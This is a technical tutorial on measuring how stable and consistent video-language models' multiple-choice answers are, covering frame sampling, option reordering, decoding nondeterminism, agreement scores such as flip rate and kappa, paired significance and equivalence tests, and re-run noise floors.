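# Measuring the Stability and Consistency of Video-Language Models' Answers

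## What a consistency test measures and why accuracy misses it

A video-language model takes video frames and text as input and produces text. People typically use it to caption videos, summarise them and answer questions about them. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of clips and questions with an answer key. They usually report accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key.

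A consistency test uses the same clips and questions as an accuracy test but measures how often the model's answers change. The tester asks the model each question several times, each time changing a detail that should make no difference, such as the order of the answer options. A model can score well on accuracy and still do badly on this test. Accuracy is a total over the whole benchmark, so an answer that changes from right to wrong is offset by one that changes from wrong to right.

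Three benchmarks matter most for what follows. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) has over 5,000 five-option questions about three-minute clips from wearable cameras. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 20 tasks of 200 multiple-choice questions each, mostly on clips of 5 to 35 seconds, and its tasks were designed to require more than a single frame. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) has the longest videos, with 2,700 four-option questions on 900 videos lasting between 11 seconds and an hour.

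### One question, from clip to score

One of MVBench's sample questions is "What happened after the person took the food?" The options are (A) ate the medicine, (B) tidied up the blanket, (C) put down the cup, glass or bottle, and (D) took the box. Suppose the clip lasts 24 seconds and the person puts down a cup between the 13th and the 14th second, so the correct answer is C.

A program picks which frames of the clip the model sees, usually on an evenly spaced grid. The number of frames is the frame budget. Fu and colleagues followed each model's official configuration where they could, which meant 4 frames for Qwen-VL-Chat and 384 for GPT-4o. With a budget of eight, our clip yields one frame every three seconds. The result also depends on the sampling offset, which is where the first frame falls. A grid that starts at zero has frames at 12 and 15 seconds and misses the whole movement, but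 shifting it by half a step puts a frame at 13.5 seconds, when the hand is on the cup. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, found both conventions in existing evaluation software and knew of no benchmark protocol that states which one applies. They also had to choose a frame size, and shrank each frame to at most 360 pixels on its longer side.

The model then processes the frames in three steps, which *VIDEOSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes as functions. A visual encoder turns each frame I_t into a list of numbers, Z_t = φ_v(I_t). A projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, H = φ_p(Z). The language model F then produces the reply from the converted frames and the prompt Q, Y = F(H; Q). Unless someone retrains the model, a different reply can only come from different frames, a different prompt, or the way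 the computer carries out the calculation and picks the words.

Whoever writes the prompt also chooses the wording of the question, the order of the options and the instructions. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and five in 120. The common prompt that Fu and colleagues used tells the model to respond with only the letter of the correct option. Li and colleagues put the option letters in parentheses and begin the model's reply with "Best Option: (", so that a letter has to come next.

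The next step is decoding, which turns the language model's output into text. The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is. Above zero, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which higher temperatures make more even. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both use greedy decoding to keep deliberate randomness out of their results, but some variation can remain. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the computer processes it alone or in a batch with others. Batching changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference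 can determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

Finally, a program has to find the answer in the reply and compare it with the key, which is hard to do reliably. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of a text model's replies to mathematics problems with three different extraction rules. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. Zhu and colleagues had a related problem with MiMo-VL, a video-language model tuned for reasoning. It opened every reply with a marker for its reasoning, and because they allowed only four tokens per reply, the replies ended before giving an answer letter. They had to supply an empty reasoning block to get the letters.

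All this assumes multiple choice. In open-ended evaluation the model answers in its own words, which is closer to ordinary use but harder to score. Mangalam and colleagues avoided it because the standard metrics for comparing texts have well-known shortcomings. Li and colleagues avoided it because scoring would require either people or another language model with its own biases. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (Zhang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) did use open-ended questions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as correct. This removes the effect of option order, but the results then depend on the choice of grader and cut-off. Multiple choice also lets a model gain marks by guessing, since a random letter is right a quarter of the time on Video-MME and a fifth of the time on EgoSchema.

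### Four properties of an answer

People often confuse four properties that one might want in an answer to the cup question. Accuracy is agreement with the answer key. Factuality is whether what the model says is true of the video; a false or unsupported statement is a hallucination. Run-to-run stability means giving the same answer when exactly the same input is repeated. Consistency means giving compatible answers when the input changes in a way that should not change the answer. Each of the imaginary models below has only one of these properties.

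| What the model does with the cup question | What it has |
|---|---|
| On the one scored run it answers C, and adds that the cup went into a sink that is nowhere in the clip. A second run gives A, and a reworded question gives D. | Accuracy |
| It writes that the person "did not eat medicine (A) but put down a cup". The program reads off the first letter, A, and marks it wrong. Other runs and other wordings bring false answers. | Factuality |
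| It answers A every time, whatever option stands next to that letter. | Run-to-run stability |
| At a high temperature, it names the blanket in most runs and something else in the rest. The blanket stays the most frequent answer under every wording and option order. | Consistency |

The test in the last row works only because it compares consensus answers, meaning the most frequent answer over several runs. A tester who compared single runs could not separate any effect of the wording from random variation without first measuring how much the answers vary when nothing is changed.

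The properties are not fully independent either. Two true statements about the same clip cannot contradict each other, so a model whose answers were true under every wording and order would also be consistent. But a consistent model's answers need not be true, as the blanket example shows. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) similarly lists accuracy, reproducibility on identical prompts and robustness to similar queries as separate components for language models in general, though it counts hallucination under accuracy. Separating hallucination from accuracy is useful for multiple-choice video questions, because a key that records only a letter cannot show whether the model had a true reason for choosing it.

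Real models can also have nearly the same accuracy but differ in consistency. Zhang and colleagues wrote five versions of each question: the original, a rephrasing, one with a correct hint, one with a misleading hint and a multiple-choice version. Their robustness score is the share of videos on which a model got all five versions right, counting only videos on which it got the original right. InternVL-2.5-38B and LLaVA-Video-72B got 24.6% and 24.4% of the original questions right, but their robustness scores were 11.1% and 19.7%.

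*Video-MME-v2* (2026), the successor to Video-MME, addresses this sort of gap by ranking models on how many questions they get right together within groups of four related ones. It reports ordinary accuracy only for reference.

### Which changes should alter the answer

A tester who changes the input has to know beforehand whether and how the answer should change. Rewording should not change it. Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, reword sentences by swapping key nouns and verbs, changing active voice to passive, or rearranging the sentence. Reordering the options should not change the answer either, as long as the tester compares the content of the chosen option and not its letter. If a model chooses "the cup" and that option moves from C to A, the letter in its reply should also change from C to A, so Zhu and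 colleagues translate every letter back into the option it stood for before comparing answers.

Answers can also be compatible without being identical. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a man taps a football player on the head. The correct answer to "Which player's head did the man tap?" is "number 8", which is compatible with the correct answer to whether he tapped number 9, "no".

Other changes should alter the answer, and a model can easily pass a test without them for the wrong reason. Jung and colleagues study temporal grounding, where a model must give the start and end times of a described event. They reword the description, and they also move the event elsewhere in the video so that the correct times change. They score only events that the model had already located correctly because, they argue, checking the consistency of wrong answers mostly shows how the model tends to answer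 regardless of the input.

On a set of short household videos, Video-ChatGPT again found 89.2% of the events it had initially located when the question was reworded, and Gemini 1.5 Flash found 85.7% of its own. When the event moved to a different time in the video, Gemini 1.5 Flash found it 71.7% of the time and Video-ChatGPT 8.8%. Video-ChatGPT had initially located only 14.4% of events, so its percentages rest on few cases, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Rewording alone would have made the two models look about equally good. A model that names the same stretch of time whatever the video shows will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same.

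Sampling different frames from the same clip is a hard intermediate case. The clip and question are the same, so the person asking expects the same answer, but the model has different evidence. Zhu and colleagues point out that option order changes only the presentation, while the frame offset changes what the model can see. If the sampled frames miss the cup, a wrong guess does not show that the model reasoned badly. Mangalam and colleagues say that even a human could not answer their illustrated examples from nine evenly spaced frames of a three-minute clip.

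One remedy is to check first that the sampled frames are enough to answer each question. Zhang and colleagues kept to videos under 65 seconds and told their annotators to write only questions that could be answered from 80 evenly spaced frames, which makes a wrong answer on their benchmark much harder to blame on missing frames. Without such a check, an answer that changes with the frames is still a system fault that affects the user, but the tester cannot yet tell whether the model misread the frames or the sampler left out the ones it needed.

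Zhu and colleagues show that this kind of fault can be hard to detect. They asked a model about the camera wearer's main goal in one EgoSchema clip, using eight frames at each of two offsets. At each offset, the model chose the same option under all ten option orders they tried, so its answer seemed stable. But the model chose different options at the two offsets, and one of them was wrong. The clip was not unusual, since moving the offset changed roughly one answer in five.

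### Why repeating the evaluation is not enough

People trust benchmark scores largely because they are repeatable. Getting the same score twice shows that the software and hardware behave the same way both times, but it doesn't show what the score would have been under different, equally reasonable choices. This is because the second run repeats every hidden choice made in the first, including the offset, the option order, the prompt and the rule for extracting the answer letter.

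Zhu and colleagues tested three models on 500 questions from each of the three benchmarks. When an input was repeated within a run, the model gave the same answer as before in all 2,952 cases. Across ten option orders, 54.0% of the answers changed at least once, but no model's accuracy on any one benchmark moved by more than 5.8 points.

A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. For example, a model might answer 300 of 500 questions correctly, for a score of 60%. If reordering the options turns 60 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right, the model now has 295 right, or 59%. Most readers would call that the same result, although 115 answers have changed between right and wrong. Some of the other answers may have changed from one wrong option to another, which does not affect accuracy.

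Verma separates three requirements: byte-identical replay of the text, a stable outcome on each task, and stable aggregate statistics. Getting the same benchmark score again meets only the last.

### Who needs stable answers

People who rank models have reason to measure consistency. Zhu and colleagues tested InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL with ten orders of the answer options. On both MVBench and Video-MME, one order reversed the ranking that the other nine gave. Published leaderboards normally use a single order.

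*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* lists other uses that assume a prompt always gets the same answer. One is regression testing, in which engineers re-run old tests to see whether an update has broken anything. If an answer changes on its own, it looks like a fault caused by the update. Another is using one language model to judge the output of others, where the verdict could depend on what else the server was processing. The last is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

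Levinson and Feldman argue that organisations choosing a model for a particular purpose, especially in high-stakes settings, cannot establish that it is fit for use from its success on separate tasks alone. An individual user who asks about a single clip gets one answer rather than an average over many. Zhang and colleagues justify their reworded questions partly as a way to help users gauge how reliable a model is.

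## Choosing the scores and the number of questions

A consistency test produces a table of answers, with a row for each question and a column for each condition. A condition is a particular option order, sampling offset or wording, or a repeat run. Several scores can summarize this table as a single number, and they can give very different impressions of a model's stability. In one example below, the same model is 18% unstable by one score and 65% unstable by another.

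In the formulas, n is the number of questions and K is the number of conditions. The model's choice on question i under condition k is a_ik, identified by the option's content rather than its letter. The value y_ik is 1 if that choice matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

### Scores that ignore the answer key

Pairwise disagreement is the share of questions that the model answers differently under two given conditions, j and k:

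D(j, k) = (1/n) Σ_i [a_ij ≠ a_ik]

The expected value of a score that compares two conditions does not depend on how many other conditions the tester tried. With more than two conditions, the tester can average the score over all pairs. But a reader cannot tell from the average whether the model occasionally changes its answers to many questions or constantly changes its answers to a few.

Flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once over all K conditions:

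F = (1/n) Σ_i [a_i1, …, a_iK are not all the same]

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) used flip rate to audit how 18 models that take text and images respond to reordered inputs. They preferred it to pairwise disagreement because someone deploying a model wants to know whether the answer can change at all. They also point out that adding more orders can raise the flip rate but never lower it.

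Flip rates from different numbers of runs cannot be compared directly, because the flip rate rises with the number of runs. Suppose a model has a usual answer to every question, and each run independently departs from it with probability 0.1, always to the same alternative. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them departs, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. K runs all agree only if none or all of them depart, so the expected flip rate is 1 − 0.9^K − 0.1^K. That gives 27% for three runs, 47% for six and 65% for ten, while the average pairwise disagreement stays at 18%. The flip rate that Zhu and colleagues measured also more than doubled when the number of option orders rose from two to ten.

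No general formula converts a three-run flip rate into a ten-run one, because the increase depends on how the instability is spread over the questions. Suppose instead that the answers to half the questions never change, and the answers to the other half depart from the usual one with probability 0.235 on each run. Two runs still disagree 18% of the time, but the ten-run flip rate falls from 65% to 47%.

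A tester who has kept all the answers can go from more runs to fewer, though. Let n_ic be the number of conditions, out of K, under which the model chose option c on question i. If we draw m of the K answers at random, the chance that they are not all the same is

1 − Σ_c C(n_ic, m) / C(K, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average over all questions is the flip rate to expect from m runs, which can fairly be compared with somebody else's m-run study. Zhu and colleagues estimated the same quantity by drawing random subsets of their ten orders. The number of runs has to match in subtractions as well. Paruchuri and colleagues estimate the effect of reordering by running six different orders and also running the original order six times, then subtracting the second flip rate from the first.

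Another weakness of flip rate is that it treats all unstable questions alike. A question with nine answers of one kind and one of another counts as a flip, and so does a question with an even split. The share of agreeing pairs among the K answers separates them:

P_i = Σ_c n_ic (n_ic − 1) / (K (K − 1))

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used this score in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* to measure how often a language model wrote the same logical formula in five attempts. If ten answers split 9 to 1, the score is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0) / 90 = 0.80, and if they split 5 to 5, it is (5 × 4 + 5 × 4) / 90 = 0.44. The average pairwise disagreement is one minus the average of P_i over the questions.

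A cut-off is a cruder alternative. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, count a text model's answer to a question as consistent if at least nine of ten identical runs give the same answer. They chose nine because they wanted a model to be as dependable as a guesser who is right 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, two of their models had almost the same average accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark, 46.5% and 46.2%, but the first answered 34% of the questions consistently and the second only 11%.

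| Ten answers to one question | Counts as a flip | Pair agreement | At least nine agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 1.00 | Yes |
| 9 and 1 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | Yes | 0.44 | No |
| 4, 3 and 3 | Yes | 0.27 | No |

In the example where every run departs with probability 0.1, 74% of questions would pass the nine-of-ten test even though 65% would show a flip.

The consensus answer to question i is the option with the largest n_ic. To study sampling offsets without interference from option order, a tester can take the consensus over ten orders at each of two offsets and then compute the pairwise disagreement between the two consensus answers. The consensus doesn't show how many votes the winning option received, which could be four out of ten or all ten. Zhu and colleagues break ties by choosing the tied option with the lowest number in the original list. In their test of sampling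 offsets, 14% to 16% of questions had a tie. A consensus of a few votes is also noisy. When Zhu and colleagues randomly split the ten orders into two sets of five, keeping the frames the same, the two consensus answers differed on about 19% of questions.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Some agreement happens by luck, and more of it when there are fewer options. Statisticians who study how well human raters agree have long corrected for this, and their formulas carry over if we treat each run as a rater. Fleiss' kappa is

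κ = (P̄ − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = Σ_c p_c²

P̄ is the average of P_i over the questions, and p_c is the share of all answers that went to option c. P_e is the agreement we would expect if every answer were a random draw from the model's overall mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

The model with a pairwise disagreement of 18% has a P̄ of 0.82. If it uses four options equally often, P_e is 0.25 and kappa is 0.76. If it answers yes/no questions with "yes" and "no" equally often, P_e is 0.5 and the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.64. Kappa is therefore helpful for comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options.

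Kappa can also mislead. Suppose the model picks the first option 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other three. P_e rises to 0.813, and a raw agreement of 0.82 becomes a kappa of 0.04. The low value is fair in a sense, because most of that agreement comes from the model's bias toward the first option, but a reader who saw only the kappa would think the model's answers changed all the time. Papers should print the raw agreement next to the kappa.

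Krippendorff's alpha expresses the same idea in terms of disagreement: α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. When every question has the same number of answers, D_o = 1 − P̄ and D_e = (1 − P_e) × N / (N − 1), where N is the total number of answers. With hundreds of questions, the factor N / (N − 1) makes no practical difference.

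The choice between kappa and alpha matters when ratings are missing. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, describe the two as the most flexible measures for unordered categories. But kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends alpha when some are missing. For a video-language model, missing data should mean something like a request that failed on the server. If the model replies but the program cannot extract an answer, it is better to give the reply its own category than to leave it out, because a user would notice such a reply.

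### Strict and any-condition accuracy

Two more scores bring the answer key back in. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right under every condition, and any-condition accuracy is the share that it gets right under at least one:

A_strict = (1/n) Σ_i min_k y_ik

A_any = (1/n) Σ_i max_k y_ik

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report strict accuracy and any-condition accuracy for text models answering reworded questions. They interpret the first as what a model reliably knows and the second as an approximate upper limit on what it knows at all. Their questions called for free-form answers, where lucky guesses are rare.

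I would not apply the second interpretation to multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options gets at least one of ten attempts right with probability 1 − 0.75^10, which gives an any-condition accuracy of 94%. A model that always answers A would score about the same over ten random option orders, because the correct option will usually land on A at least once. Both would have a strict accuracy of essentially zero.

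Strict accuracy is much harder to inflate, but a low value can have different causes. It is 40% for a model that gets the same 40% of questions right every time, and also for a model that gets 60% right under the standard condition but gets a third of those wrong when the conditions change. Ordinary accuracy differs between the two models, so it belongs in the same table.

Both scores also depend on the number of conditions, because adding conditions can never raise strict accuracy or lower any-condition accuracy. The remedy is the same as for flip rate. If c_i of the K answers to question i are correct, the chance that m randomly drawn answers are all correct is C(c_i, m) / C(K, m), and the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − C(K − c_i, m) / C(K, m). Newcomb and Ochoa use the second formula, commonly called pass@k.

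### How right and wrong answers cancel

With two conditions, it is possible to work out exactly how much change an accuracy score can conceal. Call a question rescued if it goes from wrong to right and harmed if it goes from right to wrong. For any single question,

y_i2 − y_i1 = (1 − y_i1) y_i2 − y_i1 (1 − y_i2)

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. The term (1 − y_i1) y_i2 is 1 only for a rescued question, and y_i1 (1 − y_i2) is 1 only for a harmed one. Averaging over all the questions gives

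A_2 − A_1 = R − H

where R and H are the shares of rescued and harmed questions. The share of questions that changed between right and wrong, often called churn, is R + H. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, use this identity to study what happens when a model gets more frames.

Here is a benchmark of 100 questions under two conditions:

| | Right under condition 2 | Wrong under condition 2 |
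|---|---|---|
| Right under condition 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong under condition 1 | 11 | 29, of which 5 with a different wrong option |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 61%. The net change is 11 − 10 = 1 point, but churn is 11 + 10 = 21%. Answer disagreement is 26%, because the answers to five more questions changed from one wrong option to another. Strict accuracy is 50% and any-condition accuracy is 71%. With exactly two conditions, the gap between strict and any-condition accuracy always equals the churn.

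If a model scores 60% and then 61% on the same 100 questions, churn could be anywhere from 1% to 79%. It is 1% if one wrong answer becomes right and no right answer becomes wrong, and 79% if the model is right both times on only 21 questions.

Faghih and colleagues tested a text model, Qwen3 1.7B, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model was equally accurate on the original wording and in a majority vote over all the wordings, yet the grade for the original answer differed from the majority grade on 23.1% of questions. Answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these differences were between incorrect and not attempted.

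Churn explains what happened to the accuracy score, while answer disagreement is the better measure of consistency, particularly for weak models, which have more wrong answers to switch between. A paper's definition of "flip rate" is worth checking because it may differ from the one used here. Faghih and colleagues use the term for a conditional probability, such as the share of questions a model originally got right for which its majority answer across the rewordings is wrong. The equivalent figure for the two conditions in the table above is 10 out of 60, or 17%. Their "non-determinism rate" is closest to flip rate as defined here.

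### Intervals from whole videos

All these scores come from a sample of questions, so they need a confidence interval. The usual formulas assume that the questions are independent, but Video-MME has three questions about each video. If the sampled frames miss the important part of a video, all three answers may suffer.

The remedy is to resample whole videos, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap. For Video-MME, a program draws 900 videos at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 900, so some videos appear several times and others never. It then recomputes the score using every question on the drawn videos and all the answers under every condition. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

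Keeping all the answers to a question together matters for a similar reason, since ten answers to one question are much less informative than one answer to each of ten questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because rewordings of the same question are not independent. It also cites a finding that standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error in a score) are 40% to 60% too small in typical language-model evaluations. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites standard errors that more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated sampling of the same question.

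The two main video studies resampled questions rather than videos, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Sun and colleagues resampled 5,000 times, but the 786 questions in their central example come from only 262 videos. Zhu and colleagues gave an interval of 52.1% to 55.8% for their flip rate of 54.0%.

### Tests for a difference and for no difference

Two conditions tested on the same questions should be compared question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this to reduce the variance of the estimated difference. In the worked example, the 1-point change in accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points if we use the paired answers, but 6.9 points if we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions.

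McNemar's test is the standard test for paired right and wrong answers. It uses only the questions that changed between the two. With r rescued and h harmed questions, the statistic is

χ² = (r − h)² / (r + h)

For the worked example, this value is 1/21, or about 0.05. That is well below 3.84, which chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time, so there is no evidence that accuracy changed. With 21 changes, the split would have to be at least 15 to 6 to exceed 3.84.

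The formula is unreliable when few questions changed. With fewer than 20 changes, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, instead uses a version called mid-p, based on the exact probabilities of a fair coin. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that mid-p performs better than the traditional exact test, which is too cautious. All these versions assume independent questions, so bootstrapping the difference is safer when there are several questions per video.

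The test is easy to misuse in a consistency study because it checks only whether the changes went mostly in one direction. A model whose answers changed at random on half the benchmark could easily pass. To compare the stability of two models, the tester should instead mark each question as changed or unchanged for each model and apply McNemar's test to those marks. Zhu and colleagues did this to compare two ways of giving a model the same 24 frames.

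A non-significant result does not show that accuracy stayed the same either. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often make this mistake. Someone who wants to claim that a change does not reduce accuracy should decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than this margin and the other to rule out a gain larger than it. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from −6.5 to +8.5 points, which would give very little support to a claim of no loss.

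Zhu and colleagues ran equivalence tests on a method that averages a model's answer probabilities over three sets of eight frames. Before trying the method, they set a margin of ±2.5 points, half the model's gain from having 32 frames instead of eight. Compared with a single pass over 32 frames, the 90% interval for the difference was −2.09 to +1.56 points, inside the margin. They also compared the method with a single pass over the same 24 frames, scoring the letters the models generated on 448 questions for one model and 435 for the other. McNemar's test found no significant difference, but the equivalence test also failed, because there were too few questions to show either a difference or equivalence.

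Testing many combinations raises the chance of a false positive. Three models, three benchmarks and three kinds of change make 27 tests. If none of the changes has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one test comes out significant at the 5% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank r at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × r / m. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant.

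Zhu and colleagues applied this to the eight tests that support their claims, and all eight results remained significant. The largest p-value was 0.048, against a limit of 0.05. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, only one would have remained significant. I would therefore treat the results that rest on these tests as promising but in need of replication. Their basic finding that answers change with the frames does not depend on these tests.

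### How many questions

For n independent questions, the 95% interval around a rate p is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n). The table gives the half-width in percentage points.

| Questions | Rate of 5% | Rate of 20% | Rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 2,700 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

At a flip rate of 20%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 points with 300 questions and about 1.5 points with all 2,700 questions of Video-MME. In the worst case, where the three questions on each video always flip together, Video-MME effectively has 900 questions and the margin grows to 2.6 points. The formula is unreliable when the flip rate is near zero. If none of 300 answers changes, it gives an interval of zero width, even though the true rate could easily be as high as 1%.

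Three hundred questions are enough to show that a model has a substantial consistency problem, but comparing two models takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 20% and 25%, a tester needs about 1,100 questions if the two models' flips are unrelated, and fewer if the models tend to flip on the same questions. Showing that accuracy has not dropped takes the most questions. With a churn of 21% and no true change in accuracy, a tester needs about 2,900 questions, more than Video-MME has, to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 2.5 points.

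A tester who can collect only a fixed number of answers also has to choose between asking more questions and running each one more times. Suppose the tester can collect 3,000 answers and wants to estimate average pairwise disagreement. If all questions are equally unstable, as in the example with a departure probability of 0.1, ten runs of 300 questions give an estimate within plus or minus 1.7 points, and two runs of 1,500 questions give 1.9. If half the questions never change, the figures are 2.4 and 1.9, so the larger set of questions is better. Real benchmarks mix stable and unstable questions, so I would generally add questions before adding runs. The exception is when the tester needs to know which individual questions are unstable, because two runs will miss many of them.

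## Measuring run-to-run noise on identical inputs

Before altering any questions, a tester should rerun the whole evaluation unchanged. Some answers may differ, and the share that do is the re-run floor. This noise is present in every later test. If 6% of a model's answers change on a plain repeat and 7% change when someone rewords the questions, the rewording had almost no effect. Reporting only the 7% would make the model look sensitive to wording.

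The repeat run must use the same weights, prompts, frames, option order, decoding settings and extraction rule. Saving the frames once and reusing the files is safest, because extracting them again with different software could change the images slightly.

### Deliberate randomness and rounding errors

At a temperature above zero, some variation is by design, because the model makes random draws in a sequence determined by a number called the seed. Repeats with different seeds show how large this variation is. Repeats with the same seed should give identical text, but they don't always. In a study of text models, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that a different order of computation can alter the random sequence even when the seed is fixed. The study, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

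Greedy decoding removes random sampling but not rounding error. Many models run in a number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In one example, Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. FP32, a format with twice as many bits, gives the same total in both orders.

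Errors of this size matter when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know", and the rest of the text differed too.

To find out how often this happens, they ran four text models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (the processors that run these models), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its text diverged somewhere on more than 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on MATH500 was much steadier than its text, with a standard deviation of 1.04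 points across the 12 set-ups in BF16. The standard deviation was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a harder benchmark, but that is only about three of its 30 problems.

The models that answered without long reasoning varied less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had standard deviations of 0.83 points on MATH500 and 1.71 on AIME'24. This makes sense because a short reply has fewer places where two tokens are nearly tied and a different one could be chosen on another run. A video-language model that replies with a single letter should therefore be less noisy than one that reasons for thousands of tokens first, and a noise floor measured on a single-letter model is a poor guide to the noise in a reasoning model.

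Batch size is the hardest of these causes to control on a hosted service, because each request shares a batch with whatever else the server is processing. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, users therefore see varying results even though the model's calculation is deterministic, even on a server. On their own hardware, testers can vary the batch size to measure its effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) does this with batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 prompts, on a set of models that includes Qwen3-VL-8B. Using very small batches does not solve the problem, since Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more across set-ups with smaller batches than with larger ones.

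The type of GPU matters because software libraries use different kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, for different chips. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested nine typical matrix multiplications on three types of GPU. Automatic tuning, which times several kernel settings and keeps the fastest, selected the same setting on every GPU for only three of the nine. When they repeated the tuning on a single GPU, the selected setting changed for one multiplication because some settings were almost equally fast. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that driver, library and framework versions can also change the arithmetic.

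### The re-run floor for video questions

Zhu and colleagues measured the noise floor for three video-language models under greedy decoding. They repeated their eight-frame test with the same weights, frames, prompts and ten option orders, then compared the two runs' consensus answers.

| Model | Answers that changed on a re-run |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.34% of 599 consensus answers |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.67% of 599 consensus answers |
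| InternVL2.5-8B | None of 5,930 single answers |

The two percentages correspond to 14 and 22 questions. If the questions are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 1.4% to 3.9% and 2.4% to 5.5%, so the data do not show that one Qwen model is noisier than the other. InternVL2.5's true rate could be as high as about 0.5% of questions.

The same study also shows that repeating inputs within a single run can underestimate the floor. Inputs that appeared twice in a run always got the same answer, so a tester who relied on such duplicates would have put the floor at zero for all three models, although two of them changed some answers in a separate run. Zhu and colleagues attribute these changes to the GPU kernels. The duplicates may have agreed because the software chose its kernels at the start of each run and then kept them, as can happen with the automatic tuning that Cooper and colleagues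 studied, but nobody has tested this for Zhu and colleagues' set-up. Whatever the cause, a repeat should be a fresh run, preferably on another day.

The floors for the two Qwen models apply only to consensus answers. A vote over ten orders can stay the same when the answer to one order changes, so these models' floors for single answers could be higher. Floors could also differ at other frame budgets. Zhu and colleagues compare the disagreement at 32 frames with the floor, but their ratios appear to use the 3.67% floor they measured at eight frames. Their conclusion is probably safe because the disagreement was several times larger than that floor, but a study of a smaller effect would need a floor measured at its own frame budget.

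### Subtracting the floor

To estimate how much of a flip rate comes from reordering, Paruchuri and colleagues subtract the flip rate over six identical runs from the flip rate over six orders:

Δ = F_reordered − F_same

On a set of questions about several medical images, the flip rates under reordering at temperature 0 were 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. Subtracting the run-to-run noise floors of 3% for Pro and 10% for Flash leaves an excess of 7 points for Pro and 4 for Flash.

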